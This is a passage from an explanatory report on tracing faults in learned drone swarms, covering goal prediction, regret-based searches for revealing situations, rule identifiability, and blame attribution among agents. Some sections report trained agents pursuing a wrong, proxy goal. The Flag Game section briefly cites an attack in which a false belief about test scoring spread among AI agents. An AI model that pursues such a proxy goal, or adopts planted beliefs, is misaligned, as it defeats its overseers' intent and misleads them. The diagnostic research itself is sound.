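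Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 settings to a larger set of 298 agents. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent when they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used for the fit, but the model's error was barely higher on training histories left out of the fit. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28 per cent, compared with the full model's 87.71 per cent, so the earlier stage mattered.

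The model was much less informative about the order of training. Reversing the two stages changed some agents' preferences, especially when the goals shared a colour or shape, but a version of the model that ignored order scored 87.10 per cent, almost as much as the full model. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had a clearly lower error than the model's predictions, so agents had consistent preferences that the model did not predict from their training. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which makes it hard to tell how much of any one agent's preferences came from chance.

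### Searching for situations that separate the goals

A prediction about two objects helps only if someone thinks of testing those objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that search for revealing situations automatically. The search relies on regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible score in a situation *s*:

regret(policy, *s*) = best possible score in *s* − policy's score in *s*

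Suppose a search policy always sends the drones away from the launch pad. With the pad at the edge, they cover 96 per cent of the site, the most any policy could achieve, so the policy's regret is zero. With the pad at the centre, they cover 71 per cent when 95 is possible, so its regret is 24 points. If 1 training site in 100 has a central pad and the rest have one at the edge, the average regret is only 0.24 points, so correcting the policy would barely improve average coverage in ordinary training.

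Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all situations. A second program, the adversary, collects situations where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. As long as the policy flies away from the pad, the adversary should keep choosing central pads. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a game between the policy and the adversary. If neither can do better by changing its strategy, and the reward meets certain conditions, the policy can solve every solvable situation.

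Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training mazes separated the two goals, or 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The most flexible of them, which edited its own mazes and used the best possible score for each, performed well in all three tasks even when only 1 maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

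Outside such mazes, the best possible score is usually unknown, as *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) points out, so regret has to be estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried replacing the best possible score with the highest score the mouse had ever reached in a maze. This failed in the task with keys and chests. Where chests were rare, the mouse seldom did well by luck, so the estimates were unreliable and the adversary neglected the mazes that would have corrected the policy. The method that edited mazes then did worse than ordinary training.

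The search also failed when no training maze separated the goals and the allowed edits could not produce one that did. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the method succeeded even from the same starting mazes. For the search swarm, an adversary could find layouts with a central launch pad only if the simulator let it move the pad.

Limited observations weaken the theoretical guarantee too. If two situations look the same to a policy but require different actions, it must have high regret in at least one of them. Once its regret in other situations is below that unavoidable level, the minimax regret objective does not reward further improvement in them. This would often apply to drones that observe only themselves and a few neighbours.

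Engineers could adapt the search to diagnose a flown policy by freezing its weights and letting the adversary look for the situations with the highest regret. That would show where the policy falls short, but not which part of training caused the shortfall.

### From one agent to a swarm

Both studies trained single agents. In a swarm, each drone's score also depends on the other drones, whose behaviour changes during training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MAESTRO, a method that accounts for this by choosing the environment and the other players together. The same site might be harder for a drone when its teammates crowd together than when they spread out.

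MAESTRO was designed for competition, so a cooperative swarm would need a measure of regret for the whole team. In the mouse's simplest maze, a shortest-path calculation gives the best possible score. Finding the best joint plan for eight drones on a large site is much harder, so the regret estimates would probably be worse. The adversary would also have to vary the number of drones and mix in teammates from other training runs.

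Brown and Young's model would need larger changes. It calculates an object's value by adding up the values of its features, but the value of a patch of ground to a search drone also depends on whether another drone is already heading there. A model for swarms would have to predict both what each drone pursues and how the drones divide the work.

### Cost, lost records and the policy that flew

Retraining can take a lot of computing time. Testing ten suspected causes with ten seeds each, plus ten unchanged runs, takes 110 training runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs each took between 40 and 110 minutes on one powerful GPU. At 80 minutes each, the 110 runs would take about 147 hours. If each run took a day, ten GPUs would need 11 days.

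Engineers can reduce the number of retraining runs by using flight records and tests of the network to shorten the list of suspects. Clear effects also need fewer seeds. If every policy trained under the original conditions misbehaves and none trained with the change does, six seeds per condition give a *p*-value of 0.002, which is still significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Subtle effects need more seeds, and a team with a small budget may have to leave them unresolved.

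Missing records are harder to overcome. Engineers who have only the final weights can rebuild the training from whatever documents survive, and if the rebuilt version produces the same fault, they can test possible causes there. But the original cause might be a setting that nobody wrote down. Future teams can avoid this problem by recording their settings and saving copies of the weights during training. A network of a thousand parameters, like the one Batra and colleagues flew, takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 1,000 copies would need only 4 megabytes. Resuming training would require some additional data, such as the critic's weights.

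Retraining produces a different policy from the one that flew, so it tests the training program directly and the flown swarm only indirectly. The same doubt applied to Mi and colleagues' retrained prey. If 9 out of 10 unchanged runs produce standoffs and halving a penalty removes most of them, the penalty probably contributed to the standoffs in the flown swarm as well. If only 2 out of 10 unchanged runs produced them, chance would have played a larger part, and the result would be weaker evidence about that particular swarm.

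Engineers can get closer to the flown policy by resuming training from its last checkpoint before the fault appeared. They continue several runs with the original settings and several with one change, using different seeds. Because all these runs share the flown policy's history up to that point, they also share any goal it had already learned, so engineers could miss a cause from an earlier stage. Even a successful comparison wouldn't show what the flown drones were responding to. Engineers can establish that only by testing the original weights.

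## Can movement data alone identify the cause?

Different rules can produce the same movement, so some argue that a rule that reproduces a swarm's movement is only a candidate. People who study swarms through their movement often treat such a match as confirmation that they have found the swarm's rule. Statisticians call a rule identifiable from a set of data if no other candidate fits those data equally well. In the search example, the rule isn't identifiable from the field flights, because more than one candidate fits them equally well.

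### Two rules, one flight

Suppose engineers suspect that the drones repel one another. In a simple version of this rule, each drone moves away from every other drone, and the effect weakens with distance:

*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*a*/*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>) *n*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the distance between drones *i* and *j*, *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a vector of length 1 that points from *j* to *i*, and *a* sets the strength. The engineers also suspect that the drones ignore one another and fly away from the launch pad:

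*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*b*/*r*<sub>*i*</sub>) *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the drone's distance from the pad and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is a vector of length 1 that points from the pad to the drone.

Now put eight drones on a ring of radius *r* around the pad, 45 degrees apart. A neighbour at an angle *θ* around the ring is 2*r* sin(*θ*/2) away, so it adds a velocity of *a*/(2*r* sin(*θ*/2)). Only a fraction sin(*θ*/2) of that velocity points directly away from the pad. Multiplying the two gives *a*/(2*r*), whatever the angle. Seven neighbours therefore add up to 3.5*a*/*r*, and their sideways effects cancel because the ring is symmetrical. If *b* = 3.5*a*, both rules send all eight drones outwards along the same paths at the same speed. (Both would need another term to explain why the drones circle when they reach the perimeter.)

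Recording the same flight a thousand times would not help tell the rules apart, because they produce different movement only when the drones are arranged differently. The table uses *a* = 4 and *b* = 14, in square metres per second.

| Arrangement | Mutual repulsion | Flight from the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Eight drones evenly spaced, 10 m from the pad | 1.4 m/s outwards | 1.4 m/s outwards |
| Four drones evenly spaced, 10 m from the pad | 0.6 m/s outwards | 1.4 m/s outwards |
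| One drone, 10 m from the pad | Stays still | 1.4 m/s outwards |
| Eight drones on a 10 m ring centred 20 m from the pad | Centre of the swarm stays still | Centre moves away from the pad at 0.7 m/s |

Flying one drone alone gives the clearest result. If it flies to the perimeter, it can't be fleeing its neighbours, although it might be heading for the boundary rather than away from the pad. Hovering is harder to interpret because the policy may be reacting to the empty neighbour entries in its observation. Moving the whole ring away from the pad avoids that problem, since every drone keeps its seven neighbours.

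Meeting the coercivity condition, under which data can determine a fitted rule, doesn't show that the rule caused the movement. Lu and colleagues apply the condition to rules that depend on the distances between agents, and flight from the pad doesn't depend on those distances. A method can therefore find the best repulsion rule, with a proof that no other repulsion rule fits as well, even when the drones aren't repelling one another.

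### Turing Learning

Some of the best evidence that movement can reveal a rule comes from robots whose rule the researchers already knew. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) used e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. Each e-puck used its camera to detect whether another robot was straight ahead. Its rule consisted of four wheel speeds, on a scale from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). When no robot was ahead, the left and right wheels ran at −0.7 and −1, so the e-puck reversed in a circle. When a robot was ahead, they ran at 1 and −1, so it spun on the spot. Robots that follow this rule gather into a single cluster.

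Turing Learning searches for the four numbers by evolving two populations of programs, models and classifiers, against each other. The models are candidate rules. The classifiers are small neural networks that take a robot's speed and rate of turn over several seconds and predict whether the robot is genuine.

1. A robot called a replica joins the swarm and runs one of the models.
2. A camera tracks all the robots, and every classifier judges each track.
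3. Each model scores the share of classifiers that it fooled. Each classifier scores the average of two figures, the share of genuine robots it accepted and the share of models it rejected.
4. The best models and classifiers survive, the algorithm adds slightly altered copies of them, and the next round begins.

As the models improve, classifiers must pick up smaller differences to score well, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance how to measure the similarity between two tracks.

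An obvious measure of fit can favour the wrong rule. Li, Gauci and Groß also tried least squares, comparing the speeds of the replica with those of the genuine robots at each moment but ignoring what each robot had in front of it. In simulation, the genuine robots had nothing ahead 91.2 per cent of the time, so their left wheels ran at −0.7 for most of a trial and at 1 for the rest, an average of −0.55. A model that always runs the left wheel at −0.55 has, on average, half the squared error of the true rule, because the true rule often changes speed at a different moment from the robot it is compared with. Least squares settled on about −0.54 whether or not something was ahead, and the resulting robot doesn't respond to other robots at all.

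Lu and colleagues avoid this mistake by using least squares to predict each agent's velocity from its neighbours' positions at the same moment. Engineers who log their drones' observations can do the same.

Turing Learning came much closer to the true rule. The researchers put two replicas among eight genuine e-pucks and ran the process ten times, for five hours each. The median inferred values were −0.65, −0.99, 0.99 and −0.99. In a further simulated test of 1,000 random rules, the average error was below 0.05 for more than 89 per cent.

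Li, Gauci and Groß warn that an inferred rule may not reproduce the group's behaviour even if it closely matches the original rule for individual robots. When they ran the inferred rule on 40 physical e-pucks, the robots gathered in much the same way as 40 robots with the original rule. In a simulated task where robots push objects together, the inferred wheel speeds were typically off by less than 0.1, but 4 of the 30 inferred rules produced a significantly different spread of objects from the original. Engineers who recover a rule from eight drones should therefore run it on a full simulated swarm before they trust it to explain what the swarm does.

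The researchers in the e-puck experiments also had information that engineers investigating a fault may lack. The replicas had the same kind of sensor as the genuine robots, so the researchers knew what the robots could respond to and only had to find the response. This was true even when they replaced the four numbers with a neural network. In the search example, the engineers don't know whether the drones are responding to the pad or to their neighbours. If every recorded flight began with an even ring around the pad, no classifier could distinguish a replica drone that repelled its neighbours from a genuine one.

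### The starlings of Rome

Biologists have had to work out which rule animals follow without knowing the true rule beforehand. *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007) examines whether a starling responds to all the birds within a certain distance or to a fixed number of nearest birds. The researchers photographed flocks over Rome's Termini railway station from two or more angles and reconstructed the positions of up to 2,600 birds in three dimensions.

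A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind. This pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour until the neighbours' directions look random. Ballerini and colleagues took that point as the limit of the interaction. In one flock, the limit was the sixth neighbour, which was on average 1.25 metres away. Data from that flock alone fit both a rule of responding to six neighbours and a rule of responding to birds within 1.25 metres.

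The researchers could tell the two rules apart because their ten flocks differed in density. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest, so the densest was about 11 times as dense as the sparsest (1.51/0.68, cubed). If starlings responded to a fixed distance, the number of birds within it would have varied by about the same factor. Instead, the limit averaged six or seven birds and had no significant correlation with density.

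*Kinetic Models for Topological Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* (2017) notes that researchers had debated this finding, but that it now seemed to have consensus because models with a fixed number of neighbours reproduced the observed features of flocks. Reproducing those features is weaker evidence than the ten densities, unless researchers also show that models with a fixed distance fail to do so. In 2021, Kumar and De still described the choice between the two rules as debated in *Efficient flocking*.

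The rule by which birds interact may also change with what they are doing. Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, filmed jackdaws flying to roost and jackdaws gathered to drive off a model predator. On the way to roost, each bird interacted with seven or eight neighbours, whatever their distance. Around the predator, it interacted with birds within about 5 metres. A rule that engineers infer from one phase of a drone mission may likewise be wrong for another.

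Ling and colleagues had a problem similar to the one in the search example. Birds flying to roost were well aligned with both near and distant neighbours, but they were all going to the same place, so it was hard to tell how much of the alignment came from the birds responding to each other. The researchers relied on the arrangement of neighbours instead.

### Attraction and alignment that aren't there

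Movement data can appear to show an interaction even when none exists. In *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking*, Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014) simulated pairs of animals that each followed a shared path at a fixed offset, with small random displacements. Neither animal responded to the other. When they analysed the tracks as if they were real, each animal seemed to be attracted to its partner at long range and repelled at short range.

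Tracking errors alone can have this effect. Perna and colleagues give the example of two birds sitting on a moving boat. If an error makes them look too far apart in one reading, the next will probably show them closer together, as if one had moved towards the other. In the simulation, longer-lasting errors also made the animals seem to align with each other. Perna and colleagues expect lasting errors to be common in GPS and video tracking, so engineers should measure them before fitting a rule to real flights. They can do this by recording drones standing on the ground.

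Even when alignment is real, its cause can also be misidentified. In studies of locusts in a ring-shaped arena, denser groups marched in a more orderly way. This seemed to confirm the Vicsek model of alignment between neighbours, which predicts that crowding produces order. But Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) point out in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* that density and order rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them a locust responds to.

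Sayin and colleagues surrounded a real locust with projected ones. They varied the density of the virtual swarm from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and, independently, how well its members agreed in direction. The real locust's alignment depended strongly on that agreement and not significantly on density. In another test, they placed a locust between two virtual bands marching in the same direction. A locust that matched its neighbours' headings would have marched with them, but most headed towards one band or the other, at roughly a right angle to the march. The researchers conclude that locusts pursue their neighbours and do not explicitly align with them.

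Movement data from learned agents can be equally misleading. Mi and colleagues' simulated prey flew in the same direction as their neighbours, so an engineer could easily have fitted a rule in which they matched headings. That rule would have predicted much of their movement but been wrong about the cause, because prey retrained without access to their neighbours' orientation also aligned. The retrained prey could not have inferred the headings, since they observed only their neighbours' positions and their networks had no memory for tracking how those positions changed. They may have aligned because prey in nearly the same place observed the same predators and turned the same way. An engineer who believed the alignment rule might try to loosen the group by hiding the neighbours' orientation and retraining, but the prey would still align.

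### Choosing flights that separate the rules

Movement data can show what a swarm responds to if engineers choose flights in which the candidate rules predict different movement. Recordings of the fault alone will often not be enough, because the fault may always appear under the same conditions.

Varying the starting conditions is the simplest way to get such flights. For the search swarm, engineers could change the number of drones, their spacing and the position of the ring relative to the pad. They can also disturb a flight already under way. Suppose a gust moves one drone 5 degrees around the ring when it is 10 metres from the pad. Under mutual repulsion, the drone would drift back towards the middle of the gap at about 0.18 metres per second, whereas under flight from the pad it would continue outwards in its new direction. Mi and colleagues' sudden push was a disturbance of this kind.

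Engineers should then test each rule on flights made under different conditions from those used to fit it. Setting aside a random tenth of the recordings is not enough, because those flights would have the same even ring as the rest and both rules would predict them equally well. Engineers could instead use rules fitted to eight drones to predict how long four drones take to get from 10 to 50 metres from the pad. With the values in the table, the prediction is 200 seconds under mutual repulsion and 86 seconds under flight from the pad.

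The drones might also combine the two rules. At 10 metres from the pad, the outward speed of *n* evenly spaced drones would then be

speed = *b*/10 + (*n* − 1)*a*/20

If a lone drone flew at 0.7 metres per second and eight drones flew at 1.4, *b* would be 7 and *a* would be 2. Four drones should then fly at 1.0. If they flew at 1.3, the combined rule would be wrong too, perhaps because each drone responds only to its nearest neighbours.

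A computer can help to choose the next flight. Li, Gauci and Groß describe an earlier method, the estimation-exploration algorithm, which simulates many possible tests and carries out the one for which the candidate models' predictions differ most. They also suggest letting classifiers select the conditions under which they observe a system, since this can reveal information that passive observation misses. The two rules in the table differ most in their predictions for the lone drone, by 1.4 metres per second. The engineers might still prefer to move the ring of eight away from the pad. The predictions then differ by only 0.7 metres per second, but the policy's observations are much closer to those in its training.

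## Is the cause in one drone or in the whole swarm?

Well-chosen flights can show what the drones respond to, but not how many drones it takes to produce the fault. Some investigators expect to trace the fault to a particular drone, so they remove, replace or alter one at a time and measure the change. Others expect it to depend on the make-up of the swarm, such as its size or the share of drones with good information, in which case changing any single drone may have little effect.

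### Removing one drone at a time

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, search a site. Engineers fly every possible group of them in a simulator and record how much of the site each group covers.

| Drones flying | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 40 |
| B | 40 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C | 50 |
| B and C | 50 |
| A, B and C | 80 |

The simplest test is to remove one drone from the full team. Without drone A, coverage falls from 80 to 50, so A seems to contribute 30 points. B also seems to contribute 30, and C 10. These figures add up to 70 rather than 80 because A and B search some of the same ground. When either is removed, the other still covers that ground, so neither drone's figure includes it.

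The Shapley value, applied here to drones instead of a network's inputs, divides the full 80 points among the drones. Each drone's share is the average number of points it adds when it joins the team, taken over all the orders in which the drones could join.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 40 | 10 |
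| B, C, A | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **10** |

If the drones share weights, all three run the same network, so C's low value must come from its situation or its hardware, not from a worse policy. C may have started in a corner that its teammates had already searched, or it may have a misaligned camera. As with an idle drone, swapping C with another drone would show which.

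Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, calculated Shapley values for agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. In one game, three simulated predators chased a prey. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster predators had higher values, and the slowest predator's value was close to zero. In another game, six agents harvested apples, and one that wandered about without picking any had a value near zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450.

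The values depend on what "removing" an agent means. Heuillet and colleagues tried making the missing agent stand still, act at random or copy the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In the apple game, standing still and copying gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while random actions and copying gave values that differed by 20.5. The researchers preferred standing still because agents that kept moving could strip a tree of all its apples, and the tree then stopped producing more. None of these options is neutral for drones. A hovering drone is still an obstacle, and one with random motor commands will probably crash. Taking the drone away altogether leaves an empty place in its neighbours' observations.

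As with a network's inputs, exact values soon become impractical to compute, because 32 drones can form about 4.3 billion groups. Heuillet and colleagues instead sampled groups at random. For three equally fast predators, their results were within 5 per cent of the exact values on average. With 1,000 samples per drone and two flights per sample, a swarm of eight would need 16,000 simulated flights. These values are averages over many flights, so they can't explain one particular accident.

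### Attributing a single event

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain one event at a time, dividing the credit among individual actions instead of agents. A program reruns the simulation with some recorded actions replaced by safe ones and measures how far the risk falls. Adding up the credit for one agent's actions gives that agent's share, and adding up the credit for all the actions at one moment gives that moment's share.

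One study simulated an economy, a financial market and a social network, with language models as the agents. A small subset of agents typically drove the extreme events, which supports looking for the cause in individual agents. In the economy, most of the risk had often built up long before the event, but in the social network it built up just before.

Their accuracy tests involved four agents and five time steps, or 20 actions. Eight drones each making 100 decisions a second would take 48,000 actions in a minute, so engineers would have to treat several seconds of flight as one action. They would also have to decide what a safe action is.

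*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures an agent's importance at each moment by how much the team's reward changes when the agent acts at random. Trying every combination of agents would take too long, so the method trains a second set of networks to choose which agents to randomise. These networks earn reward for randomising as many agents as possible while keeping the team's reward close to normal, so the agents they don't randomise are the important ones.

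Across seven game tasks, randomising the agents this method selected changed the reward 11 to 118 per cent more than randomising those selected by three other methods. In a battle with 27 agents on the team, those three methods did about as well as choosing agents at random, or worse.

An agent can be important without being faulty. In a football task, the method selected the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive it, then the scorer. Random commands would also make any drone a hazard to its neighbours, so a drone in a crowd might seem important even if it contributed nothing.

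Repairing an agent's actions comes closer to diagnosis. Chen and colleagues replaced the selected agent's action with one it had taken after a similar observation in a successful game. In a football counter-attack, these repairs raised the team's reward by 1.44, while repairs guided by the other methods changed it by −0.63 to +0.07. If repairing one drone's actions in this way removed a swarm's fault, that drone's decisions would be at least part of the cause. Chen and colleagues did not test drones, but they suggest large drone swarms for future work.

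### Following a failure from drone to drone

The first drone to swerve visibly may be reacting to a smaller error by another drone. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a two-stage program to try to find the agent where the failure began, which they call Patient-0.

1. It changes each agent's observation slightly and measures how the policy's preference for its current action responds. It then compares this response with a straight-line prediction. If the line predicts a change of 0.1 and the actual change is 0.6, the difference is 0.5. The program flags an agent when this difference leaves its normal range.
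2. Starting from the first flagged agent, it uses the critic to estimate which teammate's actions have an amplifying effect on that agent. It moves to the teammate with the strongest such influence and repeats the process until it finds no further source.

The program identified the right agent in 88.2 to 99.4 per cent of cases, in a navigation game with three or five agents and in the video game StarCraft II. But the researchers assume that each failure enters through a single agent, so these results don't show that failures usually happen that way. If all the drones in a swarm went wrong together, the program could still identify one drone as the cause.

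Investigators also need to decide what makes an action a cause. Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose two drones hover in a doorway, and either one alone would have blocked it. Removing either drone leaves the doorway blocked, so neither counts as a cause by itself under this test, although the two together do.

When engineers rerun a flight with one drone's behaviour changed, the result also depends on whether the other drones can react. Suppose drone A slows down, and drone B then crosses its path safely. B's policy is to cross only when A is slow. If they rerun the flight with A at full speed and force B to cross anyway, the drones collide, so A seems to have prevented an accident by slowing down. If they let B's policy respond, B waits and the drones don't collide.

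*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a similar case, in which an assassin poisons a cup of coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add the antidote. The paper proposes a definition of cause that accounts for how each agent's actions depend on earlier events. In its experiments with a card game, correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 per cent in total under one attribution method and up to 112 per cent under another.

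No definition has settled whether the cause of a failure is in one drone or in the whole swarm. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no single method of attributing blame is best, because the properties people want from a method involve trade-offs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and accepts several plausible attributions for the same failed run, sometimes to different agents.

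Letting the other drones react can also point to a cause outside the first drone. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) found that one agent's action often affected the outcome largely through the behaviour of other agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's effect into the part that comes through agents' later actions and the part that comes through changes in their surroundings.

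Suppose a swerve by drone A raises the number of collisions in a flight from 1 to 5. Engineers replay the swerve but force the other drones to fly as they would have without it, and the number rises only to 2, so three of the four extra collisions came from the other drones' reactions. Preventing A's swerve would have avoided four collisions in this flight, but the swarm would still overreact to the next swerve.

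### Pairs and larger groups

Some faults occur only when two particular drones fly together. Suppose drones D and E never hover for long alone, but have six standoffs an hour together. The Shapley value assigns three standoffs to each, although neither produces any alone. Engineers can measure the joint effect by subtracting the separate results from the combined one, which gives 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. In the three-drone search, the same calculation gives 70 − 40 − 40 = −10 for A and B, whose contributions overlap, and 50 − 40 − 10 = 0 for A and C.

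Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, build joint effects into training. Each agent has a number, *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>, that estimates the future reward from its own point of view. Their system, QCoFr, combines these numbers into an estimate for the team using continued fractions of the form

1 / (*w*<sub>1</sub>·*Q* + 1 / (*w*<sub>2</sub>·*Q* + …))

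Here *Q* is the list of all the agents' numbers, and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are lists of weights. Expanding the fraction produces terms such as *Q*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>2</sub>, whose coefficient describes the joint contribution of agents 1 and 2. Deeper fractions cover larger groups. The calculation grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas using a separate term for every group would roughly double the calculation with each new agent.

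In a StarCraft battle between five trained agents and six enemies, two pairs that fired at the same enemy scored 3.884 and 3.339. An agent that had retreated with little health left scored 0.552. In another battle, fought by six agents, training worked best when the fractions covered groups of up to six, so pairs may not always be enough.

Xu and colleagues compared the scores with what the agents were doing in selected frames. This comparison is weaker evidence than removing a pair and measuring the loss. Engineers also can't calculate these scores for an existing swarm unless it was trained with QCoFr, but they can use the subtraction method on any policy that runs in a simulator.

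### When no drone stands out

In the search example, eight drones with the same weights leave the pad evenly spaced and do the same thing. If their positions around the pad make no difference, they all have the same Shapley value, an eighth of the 71 per cent coverage, or about 8.9 points each. This division is fair, but it doesn't help engineers explain the missing 25 points. Each drone might tend to fly outwards, or the drones might be driving one another apart.

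People who favour the population view describe such a swarm as a whole. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group can be treated as a single agent only if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. One example is a policy and its critic. Training adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimate and adjusts the critic to make that estimate accurate. Neither part pursues the reward directly, but the two together behave as if they did.

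Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that any behaviour fits an agent that values every outcome equally, so calling something an agent can be uninformative. Saying "the swarm guards the perimeter" is therefore useful only if it implies a prediction that could fail, for instance that if one drone left, the others would spread out to close the gap.

### The Flag Game

An experiment with language models gives more direct evidence on whether single agents matter less in larger groups. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied how beliefs spread through a group when each member has only part of the evidence. One of their motives was the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which a false belief about a test's scoring system spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board.

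In each game, the agents try to identify a hidden flag, which is one of 28 national flags. Every agent receives its own crop, a sixteenth of the flag. Some crops identify the country, some fit several countries and some suggest the wrong one. In the main version, one randomly chosen agent at a time tells another which country it thinks the flag belongs to and gives a one-sentence reason. Agents remember up to eight messages they have heard, and the researchers regularly ask every agent for its current guess.

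Pavlova and Tanaka say a game has reached consensus if at least 85 per cent of the agents name the same country. They call the result collapse if that country is wrong, and polarisation if there is no consensus but at least two countries are each named by a quarter of the agents.

Accuracy, the average share of agents with the right answer at the end, peaked in groups of 16. Collapse occurred in 26–34 per cent of games with 4 agents, depending on the thresholds, and in none with 128. Polarisation rose from 13–24 per cent of games to 57–60 per cent. In one example with the French flag, 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

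To find the agent with the most influence, the researchers calculated a score:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = Δ*p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *E*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first factor, Δ*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, is how much more accurate agent *i* would be on its own with an informative crop instead of its present one. The second, *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, measures how quickly information from that agent could reach the others, directly or through intermediaries. In a group of 8, a teammate reachable by the 4th message counts as 8/4 = 2, and one reachable only by the 16th counts as 0.5. *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average of these values over all teammates.

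The researchers then tested the score in a game with 8 agents and the German flag. They gave one agent an informative crop, kept the message order the same, and repeated this for each agent. With the original crops, 25 per cent of the agents ended with the right answer.

| Agent | Accuracy gain | Speed of spread | Influence score | Rise in group accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
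| 4 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 75 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 63 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 13 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

The score correctly picked out agent 4, whose new crop brought the whole group to the right answer. It was less reliable lower in the ranking, where agent 0 had far more effect than agents 2 and 6 despite a lower score. In a group of 8, a rise of 13 points means one more agent got the right answer, and that may have been just the agent with the new crop. Each row also comes from a single game, so chance may have affected the order.

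The same kind of change had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave new crops to one-eighth of the agents, accuracy rose by 40 per cent with 8 agents and by about 17 per cent with 128, averaged across ten runs. These figures appear to be percentage points, because Pavlova and Tanaka record the rise from 25 to 100 per cent in the German game as 0.75.

One-eighth of the agents is 1 agent in the group of 8 and 16 in the group of 128. If the agents with new crops would otherwise have been wrong, their own corrected answers account for 12.5 points in both groups. The remaining points, 27.5 in the small group and about 4.5 in the large one, would come from their influence on the other agents.

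### Committed agents and copying agents

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change from collapse to polarisation with a model that has only two beliefs, the true country and one rival. Committed agents decide from their own crop, rightly or wrongly, and keep their answer. Copying agents have an ambiguous crop and may adopt what they hear. They accept a message naming the true country with probability *q*<sub>T</sub> and a message naming the rival with probability *q*<sub>R</sub>.

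Let *f*<sub>T</sub>, *f*<sub>R</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> be the shares of the group that are committed to the truth, committed to the rival and copying. If *x* is the share of copying agents that currently hold the true belief, its average rate of change is

d*x*/d*τ* = *q*<sub>T</sub>*f*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *x*) − *q*<sub>R</sub>*f*<sub>R</sub>*x* + (*q*<sub>T</sub> − *q*<sub>R</sub>)*f*<sub>0</sub>*x*(1 − *x*)

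where *τ* is the number of messages divided by the number of agents. The first term covers copying agents that learn the truth from committed ones, and the second covers those that adopt the rival belief from committed ones. The third covers copying agents that copy one another. If they accept both beliefs equally readily, the third term is zero, and *x* settles around *f*<sub>T</sub>/(*f*<sub>T</sub> + *f*<sub>R</sub>).

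Group size matters because a small group may have no agents committed to the truth, or none committed to the rival. Suppose each agent has a 30 per cent chance of getting a crop that commits it to the truth and a 15 per cent chance of getting one that commits it to the rival. The table gives the chance that a group contains each combination of committed agents.

| Agents | No committed agents | Truth only | Rival only | Both |
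|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 43% | 15% | 33% |
| 8 | 1% | 26% | 5% | 68% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 7% | 0.3% | 92% |
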